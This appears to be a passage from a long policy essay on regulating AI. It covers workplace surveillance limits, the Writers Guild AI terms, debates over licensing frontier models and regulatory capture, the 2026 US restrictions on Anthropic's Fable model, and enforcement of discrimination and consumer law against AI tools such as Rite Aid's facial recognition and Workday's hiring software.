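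Capability tests can still be useful for their own purpose, but no change to them would help the drivers, because the relevant facts are found in contracts and workplaces.

### What AI Now proposed

Kak and Myers West devoted a chapter to rules for the workplace. They distrusted privacy law's usual approach of telling people what a company collects and asking them to agree, because an employee who refuses to be monitored risks retaliation. Job applicants are also under pressure to agree. New York City and Illinois require employers to tell candidates when AI is assessing them, but Kak and Myers West expected few candidates to ask for an alternative, since they might look "difficult".

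They thought disclosure was necessary but weak. Workers rarely have the time or money to interpret large amounts of data, and employers and software vendors can claim trade secrecy. Even workers who get all the data may have no way of acting on it, for example to raise their pay when an employer is using software to push wages down.

Human review did not satisfy Kak and Myers West either. A reviewer tends to defer to the software, and may then take the blame for a system that he or she does not control. The Kraków team in the Amsterdam case, decided a week before their report was published, is a good example. The case also counts somewhat against them, because the judges did not take the human review at face value and applied the law. Kak and Myers West acknowledged that European unions were using data rights "very effectively", but objected that such rights leave the work to the injured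 person. Uber's drivers needed two more court orders, and most people would not have the patience to get them.

They preferred limits that apply whether or not a worker objects:

- **Places and times.** An employer could not monitor bathrooms or employees' cars, or follow workers outside working hours.
- **Technologies and practices.** Employers could not use software that claims to read emotions, or use algorithms to discriminate between workers in pay.
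- **Reuse of data.** Companies could not sell or license data about workers. Kak and Myers West named Argyle, which combines employment records from many sources and offers insurers risk assessments of ride-hailing drivers.
- **Inferences about groups.** The rules would also cover anonymous data, which a company can use to predict which of its shops are likely to unionise.

The zero-trust framework later proposed a ban on fully automated hiring and firing. The AI Now chapter also proposed that agencies apply existing safety and wage laws, much as job applicants have brought discrimination suits over hiring software. Its proposed protections would cover managers and workers outside unions. But Kak and Myers West wanted collective rights as well as individual ones, and protection for whistleblowers, because they considered worker organising one of the most effective ways to stop harmful technology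 before anyone uses it.

The red lines are easier to enforce than a duty to review decisions "meaningfully", because nobody has defined that word well. But they are harder to draw than they look in the list because, as Kak and Myers West admitted, remote work and personal phones blur the boundary between working and private time.

### The writers' agreement

Collective bargaining is another way to make rules about AI. A union and an employer agree on binding terms, the union checks that the employer keeps to them, and both sides revisit them when the contract expires. These terms can cover an employer's use of any model, however weak, whereas a licensing scheme would have officials examine powerful models before release.

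The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, ended its strike in September 2023 with an agreement of this sort. The contract, reprinted in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023), still allows studios to generate scripts with AI. But because AI is not a person, it is not a "writer" under the agreement, and its output does not count as "literary material", the category on which pay and credit depend. The WGA's summary for members (2023), which says that "AI can't write or rewrite literary material", can therefore be misread as describing a ban.

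If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite, it has to pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra sum due when a writer starts with no assigned material. The AI draft can't reduce the writer's credit. If the studio then hires a second writer to revise the result, that person gets the rewrite fee, and the first writer's version counts towards the credit. The studio therefore saves nothing on the first writer's fee by starting with a chatbot, which addresses the problem of dilution. The studios also agreed not to publish AI material merely to get around these terms.

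A studio may not require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to produce written material, but it may require the use of software that checks for plagiarism. A writer needs the studio's consent to use AI, and the studio can refuse, for example to protect its copyright. Work that a writer produces with permitted AI help still counts as the writer's own.

Studios must tell a writer if any material they hand over came from AI. A writer quoted in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* said the rule was meant to protect pay, since a writer who doesn't know that a draft came from AI can't claim the higher fee. This disclosure is more useful than the kind AI Now criticised, because the information entitles the worker to money that a union can help collect. If the guild asks, each studio must also meet it at least twice a year to discuss how the studio uses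 and plans to use AI. By 2025 the guild had met every major studio individually, according to its magazine, Written By.

The two sides could not settle whether anyone may train AI on writers' scripts. The agreement leaves the guild and its members free to argue that such training violates their rights, and it leaves the studios free to dispute that claim.

The guild's members approved a new contract on April 24, 2026, which keeps all the earlier terms. According to the WGA's *Know Your Rights*, a studio that licenses scripts, or productions based on them, for training a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing and include details of any payment to writers. This is a modest gain, since being told about a licence gives writers much less power than being able to refuse it. Hollywood's actors ratified their own contract in June, which their leaders said protected them against synthetic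 performers. Both contracts run for four years instead of the usual three, as Dalton (2026) reported in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*. The extra year makes a strike less likely, but it also delays the next chance to renegotiate the AI terms while the technology is changing quickly.

### Workers without a contract

The guild's agreement binds only the studios that signed it, not AI developers such as OpenAI. Even a strong union needs legislation or a court to constrain a company that does not employ its members. In October 2026 the guild joined briefs supporting The New York Times in its copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, and it has endorsed several bills in Congress and California.

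Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and young people who can't find a first job have no contract to enforce. In May 2023 more than 150 Kenyan data workers who had handled content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. But technology companies hire these workers through contractors, and a contractor that raises its prices may lose the business.

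Legislators can give unorganised workers some of what the writers won. Under the European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, a platform that controls how its workers do their jobs must treat them as employees unless it can show that they are not. Platforms must explain how their software judges workers, and only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. Simet and Bacciarelli also point to the directive's collective provisions, which require a platform to consult workers' representatives before it changes its systems and to provide a private channel in which workers can talk and organise. A 2020 case in Bologna showed the need for such protection. The court found that Deliveroo's system had cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

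The directive's main weakness may be that the human decisions it requires can be as symbolic as the human review that the Amsterdam judges found at Uber. It also covers only platform work, and just four of the 27 member states met the December 2, 2026 deadline to implement it (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). California's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October.

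## Whether licensing would strengthen the largest AI companies

Unions distrusted licensing because it left workers out of the decision. Critics of corporate power were suspicious that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked for it, and they feared regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator's rules or decisions toward its own interests. A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons, so Altman's request proves little by itself, and the objection depends on how a licence would work. Critics argued that licences would make it expensive to enter the market, leave officials dependent on the companies for expertise, and let licensed companies escape liability. They also argued that governments could not enforce the rules once training became cheap.

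### The cost of entry

A company that applies for a licence has to pay for tests, lawyers and staff to deal with the regulator, and much of that cost is the same whatever the company's size. If this fixed cost were $5 million, it would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million model but more than triple the cost of a $2 million one. Some small developers would give up, leaving the established companies with fewer rivals.

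This argument assumes that small companies would need licences to compete. Altman wanted to exempt them from the strictest rules, and Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities. With a high enough threshold, only companies that already spend heavily on training would need a licence, and the extra cost would hardly matter to them. But an exemption protects a small company only while it stays behind the leaders. It would face the cost of licensing when it tried to catch up, which is when it could do the most for competition.

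In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined how licensing works in other fields. Most were lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford University; another, Deborah Raji, had signed the critics' statement after the Bletchley summit. They cited a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market, in an industry with limited competition, but that figure includes all research and development, so it overstates the cost of getting approval. They also cited evidence from licensed occupations that stricter requirements bring diminishing returns in service quality. They concluded that licensing could concentrate AI development in a few large companies, and that very demanding requirements would amount to a partial ban.

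A legislature could instead license only the largest companies. In July 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed an office that would license "dominant" platforms, which their bill defined by numbers of users and annual sales. This would spare small companies the cost of licensing. But Guha and colleagues objected that it would overlook newcomers with powerful models, such as OpenAI before it released ChatGPT. Any exemption based on company size has this flaw. A regulator that wants to catch every dangerous model therefore has to impose some costs on small developers, and the size of those costs matters a great deal.

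### Who knows enough to regulate

An agency that grants licences has to decide which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them. In 2023 the people who knew most about this worked for a handful of companies. The agency would need to hire some of them, borrow the companies' tests or ask for their advice, and its officials might come to share the industry's assumptions even without corruption. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, thought this process had already begun. Their June 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, described the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture. If the lobbying succeeded, they expected companies to dismiss critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

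Guha and colleagues' account of the technical difficulties makes this dependence more plausible, because an agency that can't resolve them itself will probably accept the companies' answers. A test before release works best when it resembles the way people will use the product, as a crash test imitates common road accidents. A foundation model has no single intended use, so an agency has little to base a test on. The agency would also have to decide when an update changes a model enough to need a new licence. If every update needed one, a developer might have to wait for permission to fix a fault. If the rule were too loose, the licence would soon cover a model quite different from the one officials had examined.

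Regulators can learn, however. The US Food and Drug Administration approved its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. Guha and colleagues consider this experience valuable but warn that a medical device has a much narrower purpose than a frontier model. They also doubt that a single new AI agency could make good use of existing regulators' knowledge of their fields.

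Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated the objection and listed regulatory capture among the risks of their own proposal, because regulators would need expertise from private companies and might become biased toward industry. They wanted institutions that could challenge private influence, and they wanted governments to get detailed advice from academics and civil society before putting any of the proposals into practice. To keep licensing from concentrating power, they suggested that governments police abuses of market dominance and support wide access to low-risk, high-benefit AI systems.

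These are sensible aims, but the frontier paper gives little detail about how to achieve them. Guha and colleagues describe one working example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which lets the public comment on reactor licence applications and take part in hearings. A similar rule for AI would let a civil-rights group or a small developer challenge a company's evidence before a decision. Such participation is rare in licensing, and it would do less good if the agency kept most of the evidence secret for security reasons.

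The problem of expertise also applies to the zero-trust framework. It would require companies to prove that their systems are not harmful, and somebody in government would have to understand the proof.

### A licence as protection from lawsuits

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute feared that licensed companies would escape liability. If they did, and if large companies could get licences most easily, large companies would gain the most.

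The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether government approval protects a manufacturer from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a medical device blocked a patient's claims under state law that the device was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over inadequate warnings on an approved drug. The rulings differed mainly because Congress had expressly overridden certain state requirements for medical devices but not for prescription drugs.

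Legislators could prevent much of what West feared by stating that a licence is no defence against an injured person's claim, but a company could still tell a jury that the government had examined its model and found it acceptable. West's other concern, that licensing would become a checkbox exercise, is harder to fix with a clause in the law because it depends on the quality of the tests. A vague standard for a general-purpose model is easier to satisfy on paper than a standard for software that reads X-rays, for example.

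### Cheap training and enforcement

Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument was that licensing would not work because malicious developers would not apply. To catch them, a government could require data centres to report any customer who used more than a certain amount of computing power. But better chips and algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so the government would have to keep lowering the reporting threshold. Eventually it would be monitoring a vast number of ordinary customers, and it would need other countries to do the same.

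They illustrated the trend with image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training a program to the same level of performance fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, a language model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later.

Their other example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs) for 60 days, or 552,960 GPU-hours. Amazon's cloud rented out these processors for between $1.44 and $4.10 an hour each, so the training would have cost roughly $0.8 million to $2.3 million at those prices. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated less than $1 million, which fits only the lower end of that range, although they noted that bulk customers usually pay less. The calculation leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts.

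Falcon was also far from the frontier. Altman had said that spring that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, at least 40 times as much as Falcon. It is hard to compare Falcon directly with models in 2026 because the leading companies rarely disclose what they spend on training a particular model, but the threshold of 10^26 operations that the frontier paper considered gives some idea of the scale. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in this kind of training. Even if Falcon's processors had run at full speed for the whole 60 days, which never happens in practice, they would have performed about 6 × 10^23 operations. A model at the threshold would need at least 160 times as many and would cost about $130 million to $365 million or more at Falcon's prices.

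Newer chips do the same work for less money, so reaching that threshold costs less each year. Guha and colleagues shared the concern, raised in the frontier paper, that models of concern would fall below a fixed threshold. They also expected the number of qualifying models to grow, perhaps beyond what the agency could handle.

Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that a licence for the most powerful models might be more feasible and could provide "a few years of time". They considered this a small gain, but it could be a large one for some extreme risks, since governments could use the years to screen orders for synthetic DNA or repair vulnerable software before criminals got hold of the relevant models. New abilities also tend to appear first in expensive models from a few known companies, so a government could keep delaying each new danger by a few years, even though it could never contain any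 permanently.

The claim that licensing is unenforceable also conflicts with the claim that it would keep competitors out, because rules that small developers can easily ignore don't protect large companies from them. Both claims can be true only if licensing restrains some developers and not others. A start-up that wants to sell software to hospitals needs to obey the law, while a criminal gang or a foreign laboratory may ignore it. Licensing would then reduce lawful competition and add little safety, which is probably what Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind. Guha and colleagues likewise expected evasion to be hardest to prevent outside the United States.

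Licences could also have the two effects at different times, protecting the leading companies while training is expensive and then failing to contain the technology once training is cheap. Critics who use both arguments should explain which developers and what period they mean.

### Separating cloud providers from AI developers

Kapoor and Narayanan's worries about concentration went beyond prices. If thousands of apps rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same person. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed having a wider range of academics, companies and non-profit organisations develop and evaluate advanced models.

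In their zero-trust framework, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC proposed a stronger measure, structural separation, which forbids the owner of essential infrastructure from also owning businesses that depend on it. They applied this to cloud computing, the renting out of computers in large data centres. The framework would bar the dominant cloud providers from owning large-scale commercial AI or having a commercial interest in it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world cloud market in 2023.

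A cloud provider that also sells AI has reasons to mistreat rival developers who rent its computers. It can charge them more, give its own researchers the best chips first, or study their use of the service to learn what they are building. A law could forbid each of these practices, but officials would have to detect them. Separating ownership of cloud and AI businesses removes the motive, and officials need only check that the ownership is separate.

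American law has used this approach before. In the early twentieth century, some railroads owned coal mines and could overcharge competing mines for transport or leave them short of wagons. In the Hepburn Act of 1906, Congress forbade railroads to carry most goods they had produced or owned. Banking law contains a similar rule because a bank that owned a manufacturer might refuse to lend to the manufacturer's competitors. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, companies that control banks may not own most other kinds of business. The act exempted companies with only one bank until Congress closed that gap in 1970.

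The railroads found a gap too. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could carry coal belonging to a separate company even if the railroad owned shares in that company. This matters for AI because the cloud providers have acquired much of their position through investments:

| Cloud provider | Stake in an outside developer | AI models of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025 | MAI |
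| Amazon | $8 billion committed to Anthropic by November 2024 | Nova |
| Google | About 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 | Gemini |

Later investments will have changed the exact shares. The framework's ban on commercial interests would force the companies to sell their stakes and to choose between their cloud businesses and their own models. A ban on outright ownership would leave the stakes in place. For Google, the framework's ban would mean breaking up operations that share chips, data centres and researchers.

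One objection is that separation could weaken competition among AI developers. Microsoft's money helped OpenAI challenge Google, and investments by Amazon and Google helped Anthropic challenge OpenAI. Developers could look for other investors, but few others can offer both billions of dollars and the computers to train on. The rule would also not cover Nvidia, whose chips most developers need. "Large-scale commercial AI" is also hard to define when every cloud provider builds AI into its office software or search engine.

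The framework also proposed rules for gatekeepers, companies that control a service through which other businesses reach their customers. The rules would bar a gatekeeper from favouring its own products over those of businesses that rely on it. The European Union's Digital Markets Act contains similar duties, but when the European Commission named the first six gatekeepers in September 2023, it did not list any of their cloud services. Such rules preserve the benefits of joint ownership, but they require the constant supervision that separation is meant to avoid.

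Separation deals with market power, so it is not really a substitute for licensing, which deals with dangerous models. An independent developer can release a dangerous model as easily as a developer that Microsoft partly owns. A government could adopt both separation and licensing, and the frontier paper's call for action against abuses of market dominance is compatible with doing so.

### The White House and Fable in 2026

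The American government came close to licensing frontier models in the summer of 2026, although President Trump had opposed heavy regulation of AI. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models could voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and would help officials choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

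Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or its publicly available counterpart, Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic found the restriction too complicated to enforce and switched off both models for everyone.

Accounts of the reason for the decision differ. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a report from Amazon about a jailbreak apparently prompted it, and the government acted without a formal testing process or agreed threshold. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Fox Business journalist Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the release.

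The department withdrew its licence requirement on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and users began to regain access the next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received permission for a broad launch in July.

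Critics on the left and right called this licensing under another name. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) described a "licensing system in disguise" in which companies that refused the voluntary tests could expect retaliation. Londoño also opposed formal approval, but thought it would at least give companies public reasons and a chance to appeal. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal Center for American Progress, reached a similar conclusion but accepted that another administration might have restricted Mythos for legitimate reasons.

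The legal basis was also doubtful. An article in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully impose a permit system without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considered export-control law a strained fit for the Fable directive. The Biden administration had planned a control category for AI model weights, but Trump's own officials had rescinded that rule in May 2025.

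These events don't look much like an industry controlling its regulator. The government shut down one leading company's newest product and delayed another's. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, quoted three unnamed people who said it had also decided to exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the voluntary vetting. The direct burden therefore fell on the leading companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, saw power moving from the companies to the government. Anderljung and colleagues had warned in 2023 that narrow political interests could abuse control over frontier models, a danger largely missing from the argument about capture.

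The argument about expertise is better supported. If Transformer's account is right, the government acted on information from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and makes competing models. The Commerce Department then settled the terms of Fable's return privately with Anthropic. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that in August the White House showed the finished voluntary framework to a select group of technology companies and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

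Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. They included Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America as well as conservative groups such as Americans for Prosperity. The signatories warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They did not identify any business that a smaller company had already lost.

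Fable's withdrawal also bears on whether licensing can be enforced. The government could remove the model quickly because Anthropic controlled access to it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the exemption leaves Kapoor and Narayanan's problem unsolved. Lutnick spoke of approval, but nothing in the June order gives companies the defence West feared against claims by people their models injure.

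The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not even know which models it covered. A start-up planning its first large model would have to guess whether the framework applied, while a company that attended the August meeting could at least ask the officials it met.

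## Enforcing existing law first

Governments can act against many of the AI systems that injure people without a licensing system or a new agency. The zero-trust framework's first principle therefore called for vigorous enforcement of existing laws. Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC suspected that industry leaders were asking Congress for a new agency partly because it would delay accountability. Congress would have to pass a statute, the president would have to appoint the agency's leaders, and its staff would have to write rules that companies could then challenge in court. In the meantime, the agency could do nothing for a woman rejected by hiring software, but the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already forbids employers to discriminate against her.

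The three groups listed statutes against discrimination in jobs, housing, credit and voting, along with consumer protection law. They also wanted officials to use competition law against practices such as tying, in which a company makes customers take one product to get another.

Critics who wanted existing law enforced first were largely asking officials to keep a promise. In April 2023, the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* declared that existing law applies to automated systems just as it applies to other practices. The statement came from the heads of four federal agencies: Rohit Chopra of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Kristen Clarke of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, Charlotte Burrows of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), and Lina Khan of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).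 "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," Khan said in a CFPB press release.

The enforcement agencies defined automated systems to include any software that helps people complete tasks or make decisions, so the definition covered the narrow scoring programs that frontier rules leave out. EPIC's *Key U.S. Enforcement Agencies Commit to Enforcement of Existing Laws on Entities* (2023) welcomed this breadth. The CFPB had already warned lenders that they must explain why they refused someone credit, however complex their model, and the Justice Department had told a court that the Fair Housing Act applies to software that screens tenants.

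But the joint statement created no new rights. According to a note at the end, it was for information only and not enforceable. The four officials pledged to use their powers, but their successors could choose not to.

### Who has to prove what

An employer who rejects women because they are women commits disparate treatment, which requires intent to discriminate. Disparate impact, which requires no intent, occurs when a neutral-looking practice excludes far more members of one group and the employer cannot justify it. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where a company required a high-school diploma and test scores for its better jobs without showing that either measured a person's ability to do them. Disparate impact matters a great deal for AI because software has no motives and an employer who buys it may not know that it favours men.

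Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a hiring tool passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's pass rate is 40/60, or about 0.67, of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, so the tool would have to pass at least 48 women to meet them. This is only a rule of thumb, and it can mislead because it ignores the number of applicants:

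| Applicants | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio of pass rates | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men, 100 women | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| 10 men, 10 women | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 men, 10,000 women | 6,000 | 5,700 | 0.95 | 4.3 |

The last column compares the gap with the variation that chance would normally produce. Courts often look for a gap of two or three standard deviations. The tool fails the guideline with ten applicants of each sex, although chance could easily explain the result, and meets it with 10,000 of each, although chance almost certainly can't explain that result. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, from August 2026, calls the four-fifths rule "suspect", which is a fair criticism when the groups of applicants are small.

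Even a large and significant gap does not by itself make the employer liable. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, outlined how the two sides exchange proof under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. In the example, it would work like this:

1. The women show a significant disparity and identify the practice that caused it. They may be unable to say which of a model's hundreds of variables is to blame, but Title VII lets a court treat a decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts.
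2. The employer then has to show that the tool is related to the job and serves a business need. If it marks applicants down for gaps in their work history, which women may have because they looked after children, the employer needs evidence that people with such gaps do the job worse.
3. If the employer provides that evidence, the women can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would work as well and that the employer won't adopt it. A version that ignored the gaps might predict performance equally well while passing 60 men and 52 women, a ratio of 0.87.

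The employer therefore carries the burden of proof only at the second stage, after the women have gathered statistics that the employer usually holds. Women who win can receive back pay and a change in the practice, but Title VII does not allow punitive damages for disparate impact.

These claims have succeeded against ordinary employment tests. Burrows (2026) recalled in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that in 2021 the EEOC won relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already driven trucks successfully.

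### Deleting algorithms and the Rite Aid case

The FTC had made some companies delete both the data they had no right to collect and the models trained on it. This consumer-protection remedy could hurt a technology company more than a fine. A company that deleted only the data would keep a model that had already learned the useful patterns. Chopra and colleagues cited two settlements. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had allegedly misled users about facial recognition and kept their photos after they closed their accounts. The company formerly called Weight Watchers had allegedly collected children's data through a diet app without proper parental consent.

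Model deletion is a remedy suited to a small model with one unlawful source of data. A developer can't cleanly remove one source's influence from a large language model, so the FTC might have to seek the destruction of a product that hundreds of millions of people use. A judge could well find that excessive when only some of the training data was unlawful.

In December 2023, four months after the framework appeared, the FTC used the remedy against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The system alerted staff when it matched a customer's face to a picture in a database of suspects. Many of the pictures were blurry images from security cameras or employees' phones. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. Over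 five days, one person's picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores around the country.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid employees acted on false facial recognition matches by following customers, searching them or calling the police, and that they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. It also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and any algorithms it had built from them.

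The Rite Aid case supports the three groups' claim that officials could act without a new AI law. The FTC relied on its general power over unfair practices. Under a test Congress added to the statute in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that greater benefits don't outweigh. Being searched because of a blurry photograph fits that test well. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system more than three years before the settlement, so enforcement under existing law could also be slow.

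### Section 230 and generative AI

The three groups also worried that AI companies might use Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act to escape lawsuits. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can generally sue the user but not Facebook. Congress wanted websites to be able to host and moderate users' posts without facing a lawsuit over each one.

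Section 230 does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating the information at issue. A chatbot composes its own answers, although it learned to do so from other people's writing. Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC noted that the lawmakers who wrote the law thought it should not cover generative AI, and they wanted officials to file briefs supporting injured people in cases that would settle whether it does. Some cases are harder to decide, for example when a chatbot repeats a false statement from a web page word for word.

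Removing Section 230 protection doesn't guarantee that an injured person will win. In 2023 a journalist received an answer from ChatGPT containing the false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, but OpenAI won in May 2025 without needing Section 230. The journalist had not believed the answer, and the judge found that a reasonable reader in the same position would not have taken it as fact.

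### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, almost two years after the joint statement, President Trump signed the order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed every agency to give low priority to enforcing any law that includes disparate-impact liability. Agencies also had to review pending cases and existing court orders. The Leadership Conference's *Trump’s Executive Order* warned that officials might ask courts to lift orders the government had already won.

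The EEOC retreated furthest. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that represents employers, records that the agency took down its guidance on AI and discrimination and cut many of the statisticians and labour economists it needed for such cases. In September 2025 the agency told its offices to close every investigation based solely on disparate impact by the end of the month. Workers would get letters allowing them to sue within 90 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). They would lose an investigation at public expense, as an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat pointed out.

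The other signatories' agencies also cut back disparate-impact enforcement. A CFPB rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed disparate impact from federal credit regulation, as described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. This weakens federal protection against lending decisions based on postcode, one of the harms in the letter to Sunak. In August 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to abandon all disparate-impact claims and loosened the terms of past settlements with car dealers.

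This change would not necessarily have helped Rite Aid. The FTC's August statement lists the complaints in which earlier commissioners alleged "unfair discrimination", and the Rite Aid complaint is not among them. The FTC could still treat false accusations of shoplifting as unfair, regardless of the customer's race.

The administration mainly argues that disparate-impact liability pushes businesses to decide by race or sex so that their statistics won't expose them to lawsuits. In the hiring example, an employer might find it cheaper to adjust the tool until 48 women pass than to study who does the job well. Title VII already forbids the crudest method, using different cut-off scores for men and women, but an employer could still choose the tool's criteria with the ratio in mind. The FTC also objects that almost any policy affects some groups more than others.

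Burrows replied that the law forbids only unjustified disparities and protects everyone, including white people and men. An employer can keep a tool that measures ability to do the job when no fairer alternative exists. This is a good answer for employers that can afford to test their tools properly, but less reassuring for a small firm that has bought software it can't evaluate. But the administration's preferred replacement, claims of intentional discrimination, would miss many biased models. The FTC says judges are used to seeing through neutral excuses for deliberate bias, but that doesn't help when the bias is unintentional.

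In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. Knappenberger reported that, under the department's reading, employers would only have to show that a practice was rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. The employer in the example could probably defend marking down gaps in work history on that basis without studying performance. Epstein Becker Green, another law firm, stressed that the opinion binds only the EEOC and changes neither the statute nor any court ruling.

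The EEOC has also moved to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reported that it was projected to take effect in January 2027.

The three groups were right that existing law covered AI, but their first principle depended on officials who wanted to enforce that law. A new agency might have had the same problem. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* noted that in June 2026 the Supreme Court let the president remove FTC commissioners over policy differences, and a president could probably do the same at many agencies that Congress might create for AI. The article added that neither a president nor an agency can repeal Title VII. Workers can therefore still bring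 disparate-impact claims themselves.

### The Workday case

The best-known attempt to enforce existing law against AI tools began before the joint statement. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, arguing that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software without success. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

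Although Workday had not been the employer in any of these cases, Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that it could still be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated screening to its software. The EEOC had supported Mobley. The ruling was important for enforcing existing law because thousands of employers may buy the same tool, and suing them one by one makes little sense.

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over nationwide so that they could join an age-discrimination claim. That step required only a low standard of proof, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday said it did not reject applicants, but Lin thought a low score might amount to a recommendation not to hire. The group could include hundreds of millions of people, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action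 In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Lin answered that the scale of any discrimination was no reason to leave its victims uninformed.

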